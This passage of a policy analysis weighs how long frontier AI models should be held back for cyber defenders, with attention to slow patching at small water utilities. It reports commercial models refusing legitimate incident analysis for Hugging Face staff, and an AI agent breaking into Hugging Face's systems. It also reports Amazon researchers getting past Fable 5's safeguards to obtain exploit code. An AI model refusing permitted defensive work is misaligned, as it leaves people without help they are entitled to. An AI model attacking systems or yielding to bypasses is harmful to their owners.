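Some work lasts, however. A controller taken off the public internet stays off unless someone reconnects it, and a replacement device keeps getting patches for years. A short program could therefore do these one-off jobs first. At the utility with the part-time IT worker, for example, they would take 60 hours, or less than two weeks for one full-time technician.

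Slow enrollment may be harder to overcome than a lack of funding. The Water Watch Center heard from about 100 utilities in its first 15 weeks. At that rate, it would take 57 years to hear from 20,000 utilities. New programs often grow faster once people know about them, but the only employee of a small utility may never see the announcement, or may not trust an offer of free security from strangers.

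Braun expects to recruit most utilities through DEF CON Franklin, though the security firms also have a financial reason to recruit them. The group is working with Maryland's cybersecurity program to find rural utilities. NRWA may have the best chance of persuading them to join, because it already gives technical help to thousands of utilities, whose operators know its staff.

Governments could also require better security and help pay for it. NRWA and similar groups have fought federal rules, arguing that they would raise customers' bills, and The Record reports that several states, including New York, have responded by combining rules with grants. Grants address the objection about cost, but they don't give a two-person utility someone to install what it buys. A rule that let utilities comply by joining a shared service would address more of the problem.

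### Using a provider during a pre-release window

Giving a new AI model to 45,000 water utilities would achieve little, because most of them have nobody to use it. A firm that already manages hundreds of them could do much more with the model, or simply with a list of what it has found. Suppose such a firm looks after 400 utilities and the window lasts 30 days:

1. Before the window opens, the firm records every client's devices and software versions, and gets permission in advance to install urgent patches at night.
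2. On day 5, a firewall maker with early access finds a dangerous flaw in one of its products. It tells the firm which product will need a patch and roughly when, but not what the flaw is.
3. The firm searches its records, finds that 120 clients have that firewall, and sets aside technicians for the right week.
4. On day 20, the maker publishes the patch. The firm installs it at 20 utilities that night and watches them for a day.
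5. From day 22, four technicians working remotely patch 15 firewalls a night between them. They finish the remaining 100 on day 28, two days before the model's public release.

If the 120 utilities had patched on their own with a half-life of 270 days, about three would have installed the patch by day 30. Most of this difference comes from the firm's records, permissions and technicians, and the early notice gives the firm time to have them ready.

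Keeping the flaw itself secret until the patch is out matters because any firm told about it might leak it. If each firm has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five firms and 87% with 200. A product name and a date are enough for the firms to plan the work, and are much less useful to an attacker than a description of the flaw.

A firm with the model itself could also look for dangerous settings across all its clients, such as a controller that accepts connections from the internet, and write rules to detect attacks on flaws that have no patch yet. It could use the model to test patches on a copy of a client's system. The Water Watch Center's organizers are working with Vanderbilt University and the US military on digital replicas of water systems for testing automated defenses. These replicas might eventually be used to test patches too.

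Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, all launch partners in Project Glasswing, are already taking part in the Texas program. Microsoft is also taking part in South Carolina's, as is Cisco, another launch partner. None of the Water Watch Center's five firms was a launch partner, though any of them could have joined later without announcing it.

The center could pass on findings fairly easily because NRWA acts as a hub for the five firms, so one message to the hub could reach every firm on the same day. SiliconANGLE (2026) writes that the firms will exchange threat information and patches. The Record describes the latter as data about patches, which is more plausible because software makers publish the patches themselves. The message would shorten patch latency only if the center paid the firms to install patches as well as to send reports.

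Even then, the firm can't do everything remotely. If 400 utilities each have modems that need a four-hour visit, the job takes 1,600 hours, or ten full-time technicians for a month. If the firm can block outside connections to the modems remotely, it might do better to do that first and update them later. Utilities would still have to wait for the integrator before updating pump controllers, and hospitals for the manufacturer before updating medical devices.

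A window is also likely to produce several urgent patches at once. If three firewall makers publish patches on day 20 and 120 of the firm's clients use each product, the same four technicians will need 20 nights after the tests, instead of seven, to install them all. They will finish on day 41, eleven days after the public gets the model.

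## How long to hold back a model, and who should have it first

A service firm that needs 41 days to patch its clients can't finish within a 30-day window. The restrictions the US government imposed or requested in the summer of 2026 were even shorter, and they weren't meant to give anyone time to patch.

### What happened to three new models

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that block many requests about attacking software. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

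On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, so Anthropic could no longer let foreign nationals use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, so its account isn't neutral.

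The controls also hurt the defenders whom early access was supposed to help. For at least 14 days, no Glasswing partner could use Mythos 5, though they presumably still had the older Mythos Preview. Some American organizations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved it on June 26, and Anthropic restored the remaining access on July 1. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

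OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came next. At the government's request, OpenAI first released it on June 26 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The public got it on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval after the Commerce Department tested the model. A White House official denied this, saying that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release a model.

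| Model | Restriction | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Nobody could use it | June 12 to July 1 | 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nobody could use it at first, then some US organizations | June 12 to June 26 or later, and July 1 for others | 14 to 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved companies at first | June 26 to July 9 | 13 days |

Only GPT-5.6 had anything like a pre-release window, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes that window as a period for more testing and coordination with partners. If a software maker had found a flaw on the first day of the window and shipped a patch on day 10, utilities that take 270 days to patch half their systems would have installed it on less than 1% of them by July 9.

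The labs' own schemes for security work last longer because they have no end date. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted to vetted users after Fable 5 went back on sale, and OpenAI also vets applicants for its cybersecurity models. A small operator outside these schemes has no date by which it will get the same tool.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access. They reportedly finished it in early August, but the White House doesn't plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once a developer has released them.

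Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports that the rule was still unpublished in mid-October and that nobody outside could tell which models it covered. A core provider or managed service firm that wants to become a "trusted partner" therefore has no public rule to consult, and nobody can check whether the agencies handled later releases consistently.

### Does the clearinghouse work?

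The White House (2026) announced the order's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after the deadline for forming it. According to the announcement, Gold Eagle had already begun to collect and prioritize reports of flaws. The announcement did not include the number of reports, patches or participants.

Gold Eagle is built on an older system. Reports enter VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where software removes duplicates and ranks the remaining reports. Human analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center then decide which ones to take up with the software makers. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, says the center doesn't have the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months.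 She also warns that a single store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target for hackers.

Most researchers will probably keep reporting flaws directly to software makers. Rival coordination projects include one from the Linux Foundation and another from IBM and Red Hat. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government did not need to step in and should instead restaff CISA, which Congress had already given this role.

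The experts were more positive about one task, telling small operators what to patch first and what to do if they can't patch. Unlike a water utility, the government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting. But Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argued in CPO Magazine that Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck", because security teams already had more fixes waiting than they could finish.

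Banks also have a legal reason to hesitate. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a lawyer's warning that submitting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Most banks may not be able to join anyway, because the system wasn't open to public use at launch, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*.

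There is therefore no evidence so far that Gold Eagle gets patches released or installed sooner. Commey notes that Gold Eagle's launch announcement included no figures on repair times or harm prevented. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped."

### Did a small operator get a model?

No rural hospital, community bank or local utility is publicly known to have received a frontier model under the order. The order asked CISA to make such access easier only "where appropriate", and these sectors have since received mostly information. The hospital association's notice, *White House announces Gold Eagle initiative to improve cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*, describes a service that delivers information about threats and fixes. KRDO reported that utilities and banks would use the platform to communicate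 and coordinate.

Small operators can apply for Daybreak credits, but OpenAI provides those, not the order. Small banks, like the public, can also pay for Fable 5. Neither option gives them a model before attackers can buy or download a similar one.

### Giving defenders access first

Some AI policy researchers favor differential access, in which a developer decides who gets a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A model with modest hacking ability can go to everyone, a riskier one to vetted users, and the most dangerous to very few. In the strictest version, the developer or a government keeps the model and uses it to test other organizations' systems for them.

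The idea requires judging how much damage an attack on each defender or its customers would cause, and whether the defender can use the model without letting it leak or breaking something. A big firewall maker is a strong candidate on both counts. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients but has nobody to run the model, so it would be better served by a supplier, a service firm or a simpler tool built on the model. Supporters add that a developer should weigh what criminals could do with a model against the risk that defenders without it will fall behind attackers who find a similar one elsewhere.

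Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders deploy their protection in time, meaning before attackers get a substitute for the model and before the public release. If defenders and attackers each take a random time with a constant rate, the chance is

chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

τ is the length of the window in years, μ is the defenders' rate and λ is the attackers' rate. A side with a rate of 2 takes six months to finish on average. The fraction is the chance that the defenders would finish first if the window never ended. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

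Suppose attackers take six months on average to get a substitute, in line with the lag of open-weight models, and that the patch exists from the first day. Converting half-lives into rates gives these chances that a system has its patch in time:

| Patching half-life | 30-day window | 180-day window | Window with no end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 73% | 90% | 90% |
| 270 days | 7% | 24% | 32% |

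So for a slow utility, even a permanent restriction would fail about two times in three, because attackers get their substitute first.

Commey also compared a window with permanent control and with immediate release of a downloadable model, with or without safeguards. A window was best in 31% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they changed a lot when Commey widened or narrowed the assumptions. In the main example, the ideal window was 1.72 years, which Commey says isn't a recommendation. The example assumes attackers need over a year to find a substitute, but open-weight models have recently caught up in four to seven months.

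The paper is more useful for its distinction between a model being available and a user being able to run it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download in July, 11 days after opening online access, but it recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model. A small hospital could download the weights and still be unable to use them. Commey therefore wants separate dates for when each kind of user has a model working and, for defenders, when their protection is in place. Nobody has measured either date for small operators.

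### Four designs

A developer or government could use several methods to decide when to give others access to a model. Each method depends on a measurement, and someone gains if that measurement is wrong.

| Design | What has to be measured | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of days | The day partners can really start using the model | The developer, by starting the clock early |
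| Coverage target | The share of affected systems with the patch, for each kind of equipment | Whoever does the counting, or a partner that wants its rivals to wait |
| Staged access | Patches shipped, client systems patched, and leaks | Firms that want an early place, or a developer that favors its best customers |
| General release with safeguards | Attacks blocked and legitimate requests blocked | Attackers posing as defenders, or a developer that grades its own safeguards |

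**A fixed number of days** is the easiest to check and lets a service firm book technicians in advance. But the window closes whether or not anyone has patched. A developer that announces a 30-day window and spends two weeks signing up partners has given them only 16 days. It could also avoid a window by calling a strong new model an update to an old one, and if the threshold is classified, outsiders can't easily object. The government can also stretch a window by asking for a delay with no end date.

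**A coverage target.** Here the window stays open until enough systems have the patch, which is what a slow patcher needs. The trouble is how long that takes. With a constant patching rate and a half-life of h days, reaching a share c takes

days = h × log₂(1/(1 − c))

Patching 80% of systems takes 33 days if the half-life is 14 days, but 627 days if it is 270 days. By then attackers would have had a substitute for more than a year. So a coverage target also needs a maximum delay, which would nearly always set the release date for slow equipment.

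An average would also be easy to abuse. Suppose 95% of a million office computers are patched, but only 5% of 10,000 pump controllers are. Overall coverage is 94%, so a developer eager to start selling could declare success with almost every controller unpatched. Each kind of equipment needs its own target. For internet-facing devices, an independent scan of about 400 randomly chosen utilities would estimate coverage to within five percentage points. The scan would miss devices behind a firewall, so somebody would have to trust the operators' own reports about those.

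Commey suggests tying the end of the window to several milestones, including tested patches, protected systems, and help for organizations that couldn't install patches without it. These would be harder to game than a single number, but a bank with early access could still report slow progress while its competitors wait.

Under staged access, software makers get the model first, then service providers, then everyone. Suppose makers get the first 30 days and ship their patches by the end of that period, and providers get the next 30. A provider that visits every client monthly would have patched them all by the public release on day 60. If utilities did the patching themselves, it would reach 7% in the same 30 days.

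This design fits small operators best if they have a service provider that installs patches. Since a provider could easily send clients a list and install nothing, the developer could make a provider's early access depend on the patches it installs, checked by outside scans. Early access would also be a strong selling point. A local IT firm with ten clients would probably not get it, and might lose those clients to a national firm that did. Each added member also makes a leak more likely.

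In a **general release with safeguards**, everyone gets the model at once, but it refuses some requests. Fable 5 works this way. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and pass suspicious ones to an older model. They pass requests on in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless to leave a margin for error. The classifier it added after the June dispute stops the Amazon researchers' technique over 99% of the time, but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often.

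That trade-off is hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 security requests come from attackers. A filter that blocks 99% of those requests and 5% of legitimate ones would stop 99 requests from attackers and 4,995 from legitimate users.

Filters meant to stop attackers sometimes block defenders too. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. Commey recounts that commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. A two-person hospital IT team couldn't easily do the same, but its usual questions, such as whether a security notice applies to its firewall, are less likely to set off a filter.

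There is also no agreed way to judge how serious a safeguard failure is. Anthropic is drafting a score with Amazon, Microsoft and Google based on four things: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it takes, and how easily someone could discover it. Anthropic says the June bypass would have scored low on the first of these. But a company with a product on sale shouldn't be the only one to decide such a score.

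These designs can be combined, as Anthropic did on June 9 when it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected defenders.

### The case for a longer window

Some AI companies hold back their strongest models so that key partners can patch first. *The Oracle's Gambit* supports delays of 12 to 24 weeks, but it assumes fast patching.

A longer window may also protect operators who patch nothing. A spy agency might steal an AI model or build its own, but an ordinary criminal has few ways to get one before its public release. In Commey's model, a public release gives such criminals nearly the full benefit of the AI model, but adds less for well-funded attackers, who would soon have similar capabilities anyway. If Murphy and Stone are right that small organizations were safe mostly because skilled attackers were scarce, delaying unskilled attackers gives a small utility some protection,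 at least until a comparable open-weight model appears.

Releasing a model's weights also makes a mistake harder to undo, because the company can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, as Anthropic did in June. Safeguards need testing too, and Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards so that officials can test both before a broad release.

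### The case against

Foreign rivals don't have to delay their releases. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's good graces, and that "China doesn't care about that." If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a comparable model while an American one is being held back, attackers get the capability anyway, while customers and defenders still have to wait for the American model.

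Defenders outside the chosen group lose time as well. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders (quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*). OpenAI earns money from broad release, but its objection doesn't depend on that. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that allied countries can't plan their defenses around a model that another government may cut off within days. They don't think this is the most urgent danger, since most successful break-ins still come from basic security failures.

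Delaying a release does harm even when nobody is attacked, because developers lose sales and customers go without a better tool for work unrelated to security. A critic in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* asks what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer, and objects that researchers at the labs won't know which models the classified threshold covers.

Others worry mainly about who decides. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote for the Center for American Progress, argues that export controls on one company pressure every other to accept "voluntary" requests. With no public rules, an administration could secretly give one political party early access and deny it to the other, or hold up a company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to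 restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and a way to overrule the decision. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

Restricted access gives the labs power too. Commey points out that a company profits from it, through subscriptions and customers' dependence on the company, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. The company may therefore hold a model back longer than is good for the public. Similarly, a developer may release a model openly too early if it gains market share while others suffer the attacks. Anthropic, which benefits from vetted access, has asked for a "durable, transparent process" written into regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers.

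### Which disagreements depend on patch latency

Whether holding a model back for another month would protect a small operator depends largely on how fast the operator patches its equipment, so people who disagree about how long to wait may be thinking of different equipment.

The argument about rivals also depends on patch latency, because what matters is whether defenders finish patching before rivals catch up. A four-month lead is ample for a browser that updates itself within days, but not for a controller that an integrator visits once a year. If shared services let small utilities patch half their vulnerable systems within a few weeks, the same rivals would be a much weaker reason to give up on delaying release.

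The harm to excluded defenders varies similarly. A hospital with nobody to use a model loses little by waiting for it. A managed service firm with 400 clients and technicians ready could lose a month in which it might have found dangerous settings at all of them. Knowing which excluded organizations could have acted is therefore more useful for estimating the harm than knowing how many were excluded.

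Faster patching wouldn't settle the dispute over power. Even if every patch installed automatically overnight, Conner would still object to a secret framework, and allied governments would still depend on decisions made in Washington. Faster patching also wouldn't show whether Fable 5's safeguards can stop a determined attacker, or how much delay is worth the lost sales and slower progress elsewhere.

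Holding a model back from unskilled criminals could also prevent some attacks that patching can't, such as those through weak passwords and exposed devices. How many it prevents depends on whether those criminals need the new model. They may not, since the July attackers got into water systems by connecting to controllers that had no password.
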